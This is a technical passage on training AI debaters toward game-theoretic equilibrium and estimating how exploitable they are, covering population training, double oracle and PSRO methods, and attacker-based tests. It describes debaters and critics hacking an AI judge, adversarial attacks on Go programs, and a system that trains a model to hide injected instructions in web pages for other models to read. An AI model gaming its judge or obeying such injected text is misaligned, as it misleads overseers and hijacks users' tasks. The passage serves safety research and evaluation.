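In the four-step cycle, the proposer's average payoff is 0.6. A proposer that was always honest would have earned 0.65 against the same critics, so the proposer's regret is 0.05 per game. A critic that always checked would have held the same proposers to 0.45, so the critic's regret is 0.15 per game. The two regrets add up to 0.2, which is the exploitability of the 50/50 averages.

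Fictitious play always picks the strategy that would have done best so far, a rule known as follow the leader. If two strategies are nearly tied, an opponent that can predict the player's choice can make it lose every round. The player keeps switching to the strategy that is about to lose, even though sticking with either one would have won about half the time. Follow the perturbed leader fixes this by adding random noise to each strategy's past total before choosing, so the choice is hard to predict and rarely changes because of a single game.

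### Best responses in a game made of text

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies this theory to debate. It counts every possible speech as a separate strategy, so speeches of n bits give N = 2^n strategies. These are too many to list, so the paper assumes an oracle that returns a best response in a single step. A trained language model is supposed to approximate the oracle.

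Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, proved that even with an oracle that gives exact best responses, approximating the value of a zero-sum game with N strategies per player can take time proportional to about √N. If each strategy is a 1,000-bit speech, that is about 2^500 steps. This limit applies to fictitious play, which uses only exact best responses. Robinson proved that fictitious play eventually converges, but in the hardest games of this size it can't do so in a practical amount of time.

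A randomised oracle removes the obstacle. It adds a random bonus to each strategy's past total and returns the strategy with the highest sum. With this oracle, follow the perturbed leader has expected regret on the order of

√(T ln N),

or √(ln N / T) per game. For speeches of 1,000 bits, ln N is about 693, so regret per game falls to roughly 0.1 after some 70,000 games, if we ignore the constant. Doubling the length of the speeches only doubles the number of games. Chen and colleagues also prove a stronger result for games that aren't zero-sum, but debate doesn't need it.

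The randomised oracle is a strong assumption. Each of the 2^1000 speeches, including those no model would ever write, receives its own random bonus, and the oracle has to find the speech with the best total. Training a language model on noisy rewards is at most a loose approximation of this. The guarantee also covers only the average of past play, so the problem of deploying an average policy remains.

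### The test on 100 reading questions

Chen and colleagues tried the idea with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and the judge. They used 100 questions from the easier half of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Only the debaters could read the passage. One defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave feedback and a probability for each answer, and could vote or continue the debate.

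In the control condition, the models always chose their most likely next word. The experimenters compared it with three kinds of randomness:

- They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the probabilities that each debater saw.
- They let the debaters sample their words at a temperature of 0.8.
- They did both.

All three raised the share of correct verdicts, but only the combination had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.045, one-tailed). It also made the judge less likely to end without an answer (p = 0.035).

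This is weak evidence even that randomness helps. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.09, and with three variants to compare, a cautious threshold would be closer to 0.017 than 0.05. A simpler explanation is that sampling may just have given the judge more varied arguments, since models that always choose the most likely word tend to repeat themselves.

The experiment tests the theorem even less directly. The theorem covers players who respond to their accumulated history over many games, whereas these debaters had fixed weights and carried nothing from one question to the next. Within a debate they saw at most five rounds of feedback, and nobody checked whether their replies were close to best responses. The noise changed the scores the debaters read, while the theorem requires a separate bonus for every possible speech. Chen and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy,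 not regret or exploitability, and higher accuracy doesn't show that play moved closer to equilibrium.

A direct test would train two debaters over thousands of debates, with and without noise in the totals they optimise, and estimate each side's regret by comparing its results with those of the best single reply it could have used throughout. Finding that reply means training a new best response to the opponent's whole history. This takes a lot of compute, but a developer could do it at a few points in the run instead of every round.

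## What does training against a population of opponents add?

A debater trained against a single opponent, even one that is learning, gets no practice against strategies that opponent isn't currently using. Fictitious play addresses this by training each debater against all of its opponent's past strategies, weighted equally. Other methods also address it by keeping a pool of opponents, but they choose or weight them differently.

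### Winning in a circle

A game is transitive if, whenever player A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on transitivity. Each new version has to beat only the one before it, which is overall progress only if it also beats the older ones.

The game with the rhetorical critic isn't transitive when each model plays both roles and two models debate each other twice, swapping roles in between. An honest answer earns 0.6 against rhetoric and 0.7 against checking, while a false one earns 0.9 and 0.2.

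| Model | As proposer | As critic | Win rate against the previous model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Honest | Rhetorical | 55% (against D) |
| B | False | Rhetorical | 65% |
| C | False | Checking | 85% |
| D | Honest | Checking | 75% |

A developer who compared each checkpoint only with the previous one would see four improvements in a row but end up with the original model. From A to B, the proposer's payoff against the rhetorical critic rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but the proposer's exploitability also rises, from 0.04 to 0.44.

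Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In debate, knowing more mathematics probably helps against every opponent, while the choice between rhetoric and checking depends on the opponent. Nobody has measured how large the cyclic part is, though Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling in their training run. If the cyclic part is small, ordinary self-play may be enough.

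### Pools of past checkpoints

The simplest remedy is to keep old opponents in use.

1. At regular intervals, save a frozen copy of each debater to a pool.
2. Before each debate, draw the opponent. With probability p it is the latest version, and otherwise it is an older copy picked at random.
3. Update the debater that is learning, and leave the stored copies unchanged.

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses this sampling rule for game-playing agents. The pool can also include policies that aren't past versions of the agent. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 75% of opponents came from about 55 earlier checkpoints of the agent, with recent ones more likely to be chosen. The rest came from 20 fixed policies, four of which had learned to drive fast while ignoring other racers.

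Irving and colleagues worry that critics will forget how to expose lies once nobody lies. A pool addresses this by keeping stored proposers that still lie in the critic's training. In the game above, the critic does better by checking whenever more than one answer in eight is false. If a fifth of its training debates use stored proposers that always lie, the critic will always check, and the current proposer's best response is then to be honest every time. This critic is slightly exploitable, since it concedes 0.7 instead of the game's value of 0.6375. But all of the current proposer's answers are honest, compared with seven in eight at equilibrium, so a developer might prefer this result. The method requires the stored lies to resemble the ones the current proposer could tell.

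Old opponents also take up training time. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, agents trained against their current selves did better than agents trained against past checkpoints. With one learning method, they won 43.5% of games against the strongest test bot, while the agents trained against past checkpoints won 40.6%. But the study tested the agents against three fixed bots, which doesn't show how exploitable the agents were.

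*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) measured both strength and forgetting for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy video game. The last column below gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
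| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest, half hardest | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play produced almost the same rating as the best mixture, but the agent lost more often than it won against at least one earlier version of itself, which the rating alone would not have shown.

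Vinyals and colleagues pick harder opponents more often by drawing each one with probability proportional to (1 − x)^a, where x is the learner's win rate against it. A larger a concentrates training on the opponents that beat the learner most often.

Equal weights can fail because they give too little weight to a rare good critic. Suppose a pool holds 50 critics, and one kind of lie earns 0.9 against 49 of them and 0.2 against the last, while an honest answer earns 0.7 against all of them. With equal weights the lie averages 0.886, so the proposer learns to tell it every time. With a = 2, a proposer that learns gradually ends up telling it in about 74% of debates, and with a = 10 in about 14%.

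### The double oracle method

Another approach is to calculate the weights. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the double oracle method for a robot that has to cross a building while an adversary places sensors to detect it. In debate, the method works as follows.

1. Start with one stored strategy for the proposer and one for the critic.
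2. Write down the payoff of every stored proposer against every stored critic, and solve this small game for its equilibrium.
3. For each side, find a best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture, choosing from all possible strategies and not only the stored ones.
4. Add the best responses to the store and return to step 2. Stop when neither is new.

Here is the method on the game with the rhetorical critic, starting from an honest answer and rhetoric.

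| Stored strategies | Equilibrium of the small game | New best response | Pair's exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest; rhetorical | Honest against rhetorical (0.6) | False answer | 0.3 |
| Honest, false; rhetorical | False against rhetorical (0.9) | Checking | 0.7 |
| Honest, false; rhetorical, checking | 12.5% false, 37.5% checks (0.6375) | None | 0 |

The two added strategies are the same best responses that began the endless cycle in the previous section. Players in the cycle discard their old strategies when they switch, but the double oracle keeps them, so after two steps the small game contains every strategy used in the equilibrium.

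The method stops at an equilibrium because best responses bound the value of the game. The proposer's best response gets the most any proposer can against the critic's current mixture, so the value can't be higher than that payoff. The critic's best response gives a lower limit in the same way. When neither best response is new, both limits equal the payoff in the small game, and neither player can gain by changing.

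Stopping early is risky because exploitability can rise during training. In the table, it rises from 0.3 to 0.7 before falling to zero. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these methods, notes that in the worst case it keeps rising until the last step. A variant called anytime PSRO avoids this by choosing the mixture of stored strategies that does best against all opponents, including those not yet stored. With this variant, the proposer would lie in only 12.5% of debates at the second step above, and the pair's exploitability would be 0.26. But finding that mixture requires training an opponent against it while the mixture's weights are still changing.

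The number of steps the method takes depends on how many strategies matter. McMahan and colleagues needed 14 to 47 steps on their maps. On one large map with 92 possible sensor placements, the method took 18 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took almost two and a half hours. But in rock-paper-scissors every strategy matters, and Bighashdel and colleagues cite a proof that some games with hidden information take exponentially many steps. Nobody knows where debate falls between these extremes.

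### PSRO

The double oracle needs exact best responses and exact payoffs, neither of which is available in debate. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which replace the exact best response with a policy trained by reinforcement learning and estimate the payoffs by playing games. PSRO also leaves open how to weight the stored opponents, and several familiar methods differ only in this choice.

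| Weight on opponents | Resulting method |
| --- | --- |
| All on the opponent that is currently learning | Ordinary co-training |
| All on the latest stored opponent | Repeated best response |
| Equal on all stored opponents | Fictitious play |
| Equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

If the equilibrium gives an opponent zero weight, that opponent never appears in training, and a new policy that is only an approximate best response may handle it badly. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every stored policy a small minimum probability. In debate, this would keep a critic training against unusual lies even when they are absent from the current equilibrium.

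They also showed how closely agents can adapt to the partner they trained with. In a game of laser tag, they trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between runs. Average reward fell by 34% to 72%, depending on the map, compared with 6% to 15% for agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO. These figures add up both players' rewards, so they measure dependence on a familiar partner, not exploitability.

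In Leduc poker, where exploitability can be computed exactly, PSRO improved faster than neural fictitious self-play at first, but neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest this is because PSRO picks one stored policy per game and follows it to the end, while neural fictitious self-play learns how to mix its moves at each decision.

### League training in AlphaStar

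Vinyals and colleagues added agents trained to find weaknesses. Their league had three kinds of agent, all of which regularly added frozen copies of themselves to a common pool.

- **Main agents** are the ones the developers want to use. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past players of all kinds, with more weight on the hardest. The other 15% went to past main agents they could no longer beat and to past exploiters.
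- **Main exploiters** trained against the main agents alone. Once they beat all of these in over 70% of games, or ran out of time, they joined the pool as frozen players and started again from a model trained on human games.
- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that nobody in the pool could beat. They had a 25% chance of starting again each time they saved a copy.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that even fictitious play hadn't produced strong enough agents. An exploiter that loses to every other agent can still help by exposing one flaw in a main agent.

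AlphaStar's final league trained 12 agents for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The main agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. In a smaller test, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The whole league's score against other leagues rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. Vinyals and colleagues caution that their games against people didn't measure how far a person could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later improved the exploiters by giving them specific goals.

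In debate, a main exploiter could be a critic that starts from the base model and trains only against the current proposer. Restarting from the base model would matter because a critic that has spent a whole run refining one line of attack may never try another.

However, an exploiter will also find the judge's weaknesses. If harsh language sways the judge, each new critic will rediscover this, and the proposer can learn to defend against it only to the extent that the judge rewards a defence.

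### Evolving the training settings

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "population-based training" for a way of tuning hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. In this narrow sense, the term does not refer to training against opponents.

1. Train several copies of a model in parallel with different settings.
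2. At intervals, compare their scores.
3. Replace a weak copy's weights and settings with those of a stronger one.
4. Change the copied settings slightly and continue training.

The method works for translation and other tasks that have no opponent. (Bighashdel and colleagues use the name more broadly and include PSRO in it.) A developer could tune debate training this way, but would need a trustworthy score. If the score is the judge's reward, the method will favour copies that have learned to hack the judge. Copying weights also makes the population more alike, while an opponent pool needs variety.

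### Populations of language models

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) used a population of opponents in a run that took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of the company's recent production models. One model learned to attack others by hiding instructions in text they would read, such as a web page, and the defenders learned to ignore those instructions and finish their original task.

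In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Training against many defenders, especially ones with different strengths, rewarded it for finding each one's weakness. In one test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the other eight. An attacker trained against one frozen defender was good mainly against that defender.

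A critic trained against many proposers may learn to look for each answer's specific error. This is less likely where the critic can win by exploiting the judge. Every debate has the same judge, so an attack that fools the judge may work against all the proposers, and adding more of them does little to train the critic out of using it.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model inside PSRO. At each of 20 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the code or a description of the opponents in the current equilibrium and wrote a program to beat them. In the main experiment, the programs played 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors. The final mixtures of programs faced 43 hand-written bots.

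| How the best response was found | Average score against the bots | Loss to the worst bot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt by the language model | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Repeated revision, with the opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Evolutionary search over programs | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |

More search made the mixture safer, but the safest mixture also won the least from weak opponents, as one would expect of play closer to equilibrium. Results varied a lot between runs, and the 43 bots may not include the worst possible opponent. Hennes and colleagues built on LLM-PSRO, a 2025 system that uses best-of-N to find the best response. A language model writes many candidate programs, and the system keeps the best one.

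None of these systems trains debaters to argue before a judge. SPIRAL and the attacker-defender training of Liu, Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, do not train against a population of opponents. In debate, the closest example of population training is probably the second training round of Arnesen and colleagues, which combined speeches from two generations of debaters.

### The cost of a pool of debaters

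With k policies for each role, the payoff table has k² pairings. Adding one more policy to each role adds 2k + 1. Suppose each pairing debates n questions, each debate has T turns, and the judge gives j verdicts on it. Then the whole table requires

- k²n transcripts,
- kn + (T − 1)k²n speeches, because all the critics can reply to the same opening solution,
- jk²n judge calls.

The table below uses 400 questions and eight verdicts per debate, the number Kenton and colleagues used.

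| Policies per role | Pairings | Transcripts | Speeches, two turns | Speeches, four turns | Judge calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 32,000 | 80,000 |
| 20 | 400 | 160,000 | 168,000 | 488,000 | 1,280,000 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,000,000 | 1,020,000 | 3,020,000 | 8,000,000 |

The two-turn table for 20 policies would cost around $1,700, including the judge, if each speech cost about one cent, roughly what Arcadia Alignment paid. Training the policies would cost more. In the runs by Wells and colleagues, 100 training steps took about 51,000 debates and cost $250 for the four-turn version. Growing the pool from one policy per role to 20 takes 38 best responses, which at that rate would take 1.9 million debates and cost $9,500. The table would need more debates than the training only if there were about 250 policies per role. A good best response may also take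 far more than 100 steps, and larger models would cost more at every stage.

This comparison changes if the payoffs must be estimated more precisely. If payoffs vary between debates with a standard deviation of 0.4, an average over 400 debates has a standard error of 0.02, and the largest error among 400 pairings is likely to be about 0.06. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) cites a result that the equilibrium of an estimated table is off by at most twice the largest error, so a debater here might still gain up to 0.12 by switching to another stored policy. Reducing that limit to 0.02 would take 36 times as many debates, or 5.8 million, about three times as many as the training takes. The limit is pessimistic, though, because errors in different cells partly cancel.

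Weighting the policies equally is cheaper because it needs no payoff table. Bighashdel and colleagues also describe methods that train several best responses in parallel, or store all the policies in one network so that a new policy doesn't have to relearn basic skills. If the developer replaces the judge, the new judge can score the old transcripts for under $100 in the 20-policy example, but the stored policies will still need retraining.

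### Variety among descendants of one model

A pool of opponents helps only if its members have different weaknesses. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) separates differences in how policies behave from differences in how they fare against opponents. Ten critics may write in different styles and still miss the same errors. Their columns in the payoff table would then be identical, and the proposer would learn no more from ten critics than from one. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point by adding a second copy of scissors to rock-paper-scissors, which enlarges the table without changing the game.

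However, two critics with identical columns aren't necessarily interchangeable. One might catch arithmetic errors and the other logical gaps. If every stored proposer makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the two critics will have the same average payoffs. The difference would appear only when a new proposer learned to make just one kind of mistake.

Debaters trained from the same base model are likely to share blind spots. If ten critics each missed 20% of lies independently, all ten would miss about one lie in ten million. But if the base model can't recognise 5% of lies, and training doesn't change that, all ten critics will miss that 5%. Using different random seeds or restarting an exploiter from the same base model wouldn't help much.

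Developers could draw critics from different model families or add critiques written by people. AlphaStar relied on human games for much of its variety, both at the start and during training. Different prompts take fewer resources, but they work best for frozen members of the pool, since Kenton and colleagues found that training soon overrides a debater's instructions.

Training can also reward variety directly. Balduzzi and colleagues propose training each agent in the equilibrium mixture only against the opponents it already beats or ties, so that it builds on its strengths. This method beat self-play and standard PSRO in two games about dividing resources, but they warn that it can fill a population with specialists, each with a trick that works on one opponent. When they compared all the agents that self-play had produced, instead of only the last one, self-play slightly outperformed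 standard PSRO in one of the games. Keeping old policies may therefore provide much of the benefit, even without a sophisticated way of choosing new ones.

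## How can one measure how far a trained debater is from equilibrium?

Whatever the training method, a developer still has to find out how close the debaters came to equilibrium. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch depends on this. Exploitability is the natural measure, since it is zero only when a pair of debaters is at equilibrium. But nobody can calculate it exactly for debates in natural language, and estimates can be far too low.

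### Why nobody can calculate it exactly

Computing exploitability exactly requires finding the best possible opponent, which in the worst case means going through every possible course of the game. Timbers and colleagues note that this was feasible for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^14 decision points, but is not feasible for Go, which has about 10^170. Debate is larger still. If a model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^500 possible critiques of 100 tokens, and the judge would have to give a verdict on each.

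The exact exploitability might not be useful anyway. Suppose some odd string of words makes the judge reject any answer. The best possible critic would always use it, so the value of the game would be close to zero. Every proposer, honest or not, would have an exploitability close to zero, because no proposer could guarantee itself more. A developer instead needs to know how much an opponent could gain with a realistic amount of training.

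### Training an attacker

The usual way to estimate exploitability is to freeze the debater and train an opponent, here called the attacker, to beat it. Let ĉ be a critic trained to attack the frozen proposer p, and p̂ a proposer trained to attack the frozen critic c. The estimate for the pair is the left side of

u(p̂, c) − u(p, ĉ) ≤ max over p′ of u(p′, c) − min over c′ of u(p, c′).

The right side is the true exploitability. No attacker can do better than a best response, so the estimate is a lower bound. A successful attack proves that the debater has a weakness at least that large, but an attack may fail only because the attacker was poor.

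In the four-cell game from the introduction, a false answer has a payoff of 0.9 against a generic critic, and the pair's exploitability is 0.7. If an attacking critic learns to check in only 40% of debates, the payoff falls to 0.62. The estimated exploitability is then 0.28, which is 40% of the true value. If the attacker never learns to check, the estimate is zero.

Timbers and colleagues train their attacker with a method similar to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for board games. A neural network guides a search through possible continuations. During the search, the attacker uses the frozen player's actual policy to predict its moves and infer which hidden cards it probably holds.

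They first tried the method on opponents whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a player that moves at random, the attacker got at least 95% of the best possible result in most of the games. In the fixed-bet poker game it got about 90%, while an older method based on hand-written rules got 65%. The older method was also unreliable. In one set of tests on another form of poker, its estimate of the same strategy's exploitability ranged from 496 to 3,763 units, depending on which bets it considered.

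These checks show how much of a known weakness the attacker can find. But most of the opponents were very simple, such as one that always called regardless of its cards. A trained debater's weaknesses are likely to be harder to find, so the attacker may miss a larger share of them.

### Superhuman players with large weaknesses

Timbers and colleagues also attacked a copy of AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that this attacker won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without looking ahead, and 65% when it used 800 search steps per move. The paper estimates that AlphaZero with 800 steps plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

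They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which also learned by self-play. Their first attacker exploited a quirk of the scoring rules for computer Go. It needed 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, but it worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. After blocking that trick, the team trained a second attacker with about 14% of KataGo's compute. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, where KataGo is much stronger than any human. At ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72%.

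If the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is one half. A 97% win rate against KataGo therefore means that its exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

Amateurs can beat the attacker, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. For most of a game that it loses, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the decisive capture. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then used the same strategy to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, without help from a computer.

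A program can therefore get strong results in self-play and still be highly exploitable. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, and people had used it since 2019, yet nobody seems to have exploited these weaknesses before. Self-play tends to remove a weakness only if the program happens to find a way to exploit it. A weakness could likewise survive debate training if the proposer and the critic share a blind spot, which is likely when one model plays both roles.

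### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training games. The original attacker then lost all 50 games in one test, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 search steps. The developers kept adding positions, but *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 steps and 27% at 65,536.

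In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against the latest attacker. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a different kind of neural network.

| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
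| --- | --- | --- |
| Added positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the third row won only 4% of games when the defended program used 4,096 steps. But that attacker had used less than 5% of the program's training compute, while the last attacker in the series had used 26%. Blocking any one known attack took comparatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defence.

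Three of the nine defended versions looked robust at first because the attackers trained against them had low win rates. The last attacker, which trained for longer, then beat all nine. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training and that the three versions were no more robust than the others.

This gives a rough idea of how strongly a failed attack suggests that a debater has no serious weakness. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that the debater has one, and an attacker finds an existing weakness two times in three, as in those nine rounds. After one failed attack, the chance of a weakness is still 25%. Three failures would reduce it to under 4% if the attacks were independent, but attackers trained in the same way may all miss the same weakness.

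### What researchers have measured for debaters

There seems to be no published estimate of a trained debater's exploitability. Researchers have instead compared checkpoints with each other.

Arnesen and colleagues ran a tournament in which each version of their debater met every other. Each pair debated 433 questions from outside the training set twice, once on each side. From the results they calculated each version's Elo rating, and from that its chance of beating an average opponent in the tournament. That chance rose from 31% before debate training to 67% for the final version.

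The tournament shows that training worked, but it says little about exploitability. With sides swapped, the value of the game is one half, so an opponent would have to beat the final debater more than half the time to reveal a weakness. The versions trained with two other reward formulas won 42% and 41% of their debates against it, so they give a lower bound of zero on its exploitability. All of these opponents started from the same model and learned from similar debates, so they are unlikely to use very different strategies.

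The cross-play test by Kenton and colleagues is more informative about learning over time. When two debaters train against each other, their win rate can stay level while both keep changing, so a flat win rate doesn't show that learning has stopped. Matching debaters with opponents from 5% of the run earlier and later avoids this problem, because a proposer that does better than its predecessor against the same critic must have learned something. Both debaters' gains faded before the run was half over, and there was no clear cycling.

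These matches also give a lower bound on exploitability. For each proposer and critic from the same step, the bound is the most the proposer gains by switching to a neighbouring checkpoint plus the most the critic gains by doing the same. Later in the run, these gains were small and inconsistent. However, this is a very weak attack, because the only attackers are slightly older or younger versions of the debaters.

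### What checkpoint comparisons miss

Suppose the proposer in the four-cell game always gives the false answer, and the critic never discovers checking. Neighbouring checkpoints then behave identically, and the payoff is 0.9 in every cross-play match. The matches show no sign of learning or cycling, but the pair's exploitability is 0.7.

After nine rounds of the Go experiments, Tseng and colleagues' defended program could beat all the earlier attackers, and each side could generally beat its opponent's older versions. A table of these results would have shown steady progress without any cycles, even though a new attacker could win 81% of games against it at a moderate level of search.

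Comparing only nearby checkpoints can also miss cycles. In a slow cycle, the strategies may change too little over 5% of the run to stand out from the noise. A cycle that repeats exactly every 5%, an unlikely coincidence, would be invisible because the neighbouring checkpoints would have the same strategies. A developer can address both problems by saving checkpoints at irregular intervals and matching each one against all the others. This takes little compute compared with training, but it can't reveal a strategy that neither debater has tried.

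Cross-play also can't show why a debater improved. Kenton and colleagues observed that their critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Either tactic can lower the proposer's win rate.

Kenton and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they froze a proposer and trained only the critic. But they rewarded the critic for correct verdicts rather than for making the judge reject the solution, and the frozen proposer was a standard Gemini 2.5 Flash model rather than one of their trained debaters. The same set-up with the usual debate reward and a trained proposer would give the critic's half of an exploitability estimate.

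### A test that developers could run

A full test would train attackers for both roles against a finished pair of debaters.

1. Freeze the proposer, the critic and the judge, and measure the proposer's payoff on new questions.
2. Train several attacking critics against the frozen proposer, and several attacking proposers against the frozen critic. Use the same judge, rewards and word limits as in the original training.
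3. Save each attacker after it has used set amounts of compute, such as 1%, 5% and 25% of what the original training took.
4. For each role and budget, choose the best attacker on one set of questions and measure its payoff on another.
5. Subtract the frozen proposer's payoff against the best attacking critic from the best attacking proposer's payoff against the frozen critic.

The attackers in the Go experiments used between 0.13% and 26% of their targets' training compute, so a test that stopped at 1% would have missed most of the weaknesses. Testing at several compute budgets is more informative than testing at one, because if the estimate is still rising at the largest budget, the true figure is probably higher. At the price Wells and colleagues paid for their four-turn debates, training three attackers per role for 100 steps each would cost about $1,500, though larger models would cost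 far more.

The attackers should start from different points, such as the base model, the finished critic and a model from another company. Tseng and colleagues found a new kind of attack by starting from an early version of an older attacker, which left more room to explore. Martin and Sandholm train a group of candidate best responses together and use whichever does best. In some games, one candidate did best every time and the others stopped learning, so Martin and Sandholm changed the method to train every candidate, with more training for the better ones.

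The final subtraction doesn't require the value of the game, but a test of only one debater is harder to interpret when that value is unknown. In the four-cell game, an attacking critic lowers the false answer's payoff from 0.9 to 0.2, a loss of 0.7. The value of the game is 0.6, so the proposer's own exploitability is only 0.4. The other 0.3 arises because the original critic was too weak.

With perfect attackers, the value would lie between the two payoffs in the subtraction. With imperfect attackers, the range between the payoffs may be too narrow to include it. If the debate is symmetric, as in Arnesen and colleagues' tournament, the value is known to be one half. For the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the theory also gives the average payoff a successful proposer should reach, so a developer can compare the payoff under attack with that.

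An attacker may inflate the estimate by memorising what works on its training questions. Choosing the best of many attackers also inflates it. If 20 attackers are equally good and each measured payoff has a standard error of 0.02, the one with the highest measured payoff will by luck look about 0.04 better than it is, so the supposed lower bound may be too high. Measuring the chosen attacker again on fresh questions removes this bias.

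Fresh questions probably won't filter out judge hacking, however, since tricks that fool a judge tend to carry over to new questions.

**Refutation and judge hacking.** An attacking critic can lower the proposer's payoff by exposing wrong answers or by persuading the judge to reject right ones. Both increase exploitability, but they need different remedies. In this invented example, 80% of the proposer's answers are correct and the two attackers lower its payoff by the same amount.

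| Critic | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's payoff | Correlation of verdicts with truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original critic | 90% | 70% | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Attacker that finds errors | 85% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Attacker that fools the judge | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues use to track judge hacking. It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The first attacker has found wrong answers that the original critic missed, so the debaters need more training. The second attacker has found a fault in the judge, and more training might make things worse.

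This comparison requires questions with known answers. It also isn't conclusive, because a critic can get a wrong answer rejected by inventing an error. So someone has to check a sample of the winning critiques, for instance by running the program on the input the critic says will break it.

The main figure to watch for an attacking proposer is the accuracy of its answers. If its payoff rises while its accuracy falls, it has found lies that get past the frozen critic and judge. The developer can then train a new critic against this proposer to see whether the old critic or the judge is at fault. If the new critic can expose the lies to the same judge, the old critic was too weak. If it can't, the judge may be at fault, or the new critic may have failed to learn.

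Another check is to have a second judge evaluate the same debates. Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4o, which hadn't been the judge in training, and the debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98. For the models trained to argue alone, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that those models had partly learned what worked on the training judge. An attacker's advantage that disappears under a second judge probably depended on a quirk of the first. If the advantage remains, the attacker may be right, or the two judges may share a weakness.

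**Planted weaknesses.** Timbers and colleagues could check their attacker in games with known answers. A developer could test debate attackers in a similar way, by training copies of the proposer to make a particular kind of mistake on, say, 5% of questions and measuring how often the attackers find it. Suppose the developer starts with a 50% estimate that the real debater has a serious weakness. If the attackers find four out of five planted weaknesses, one failed attack on the real debater would lower that estimate to about 17%. If they find only one in five, the estimate would fall only to about 44%. Planted mistakes may be easier to find than those that survive training against a critic, so the real chances would probably be higher.
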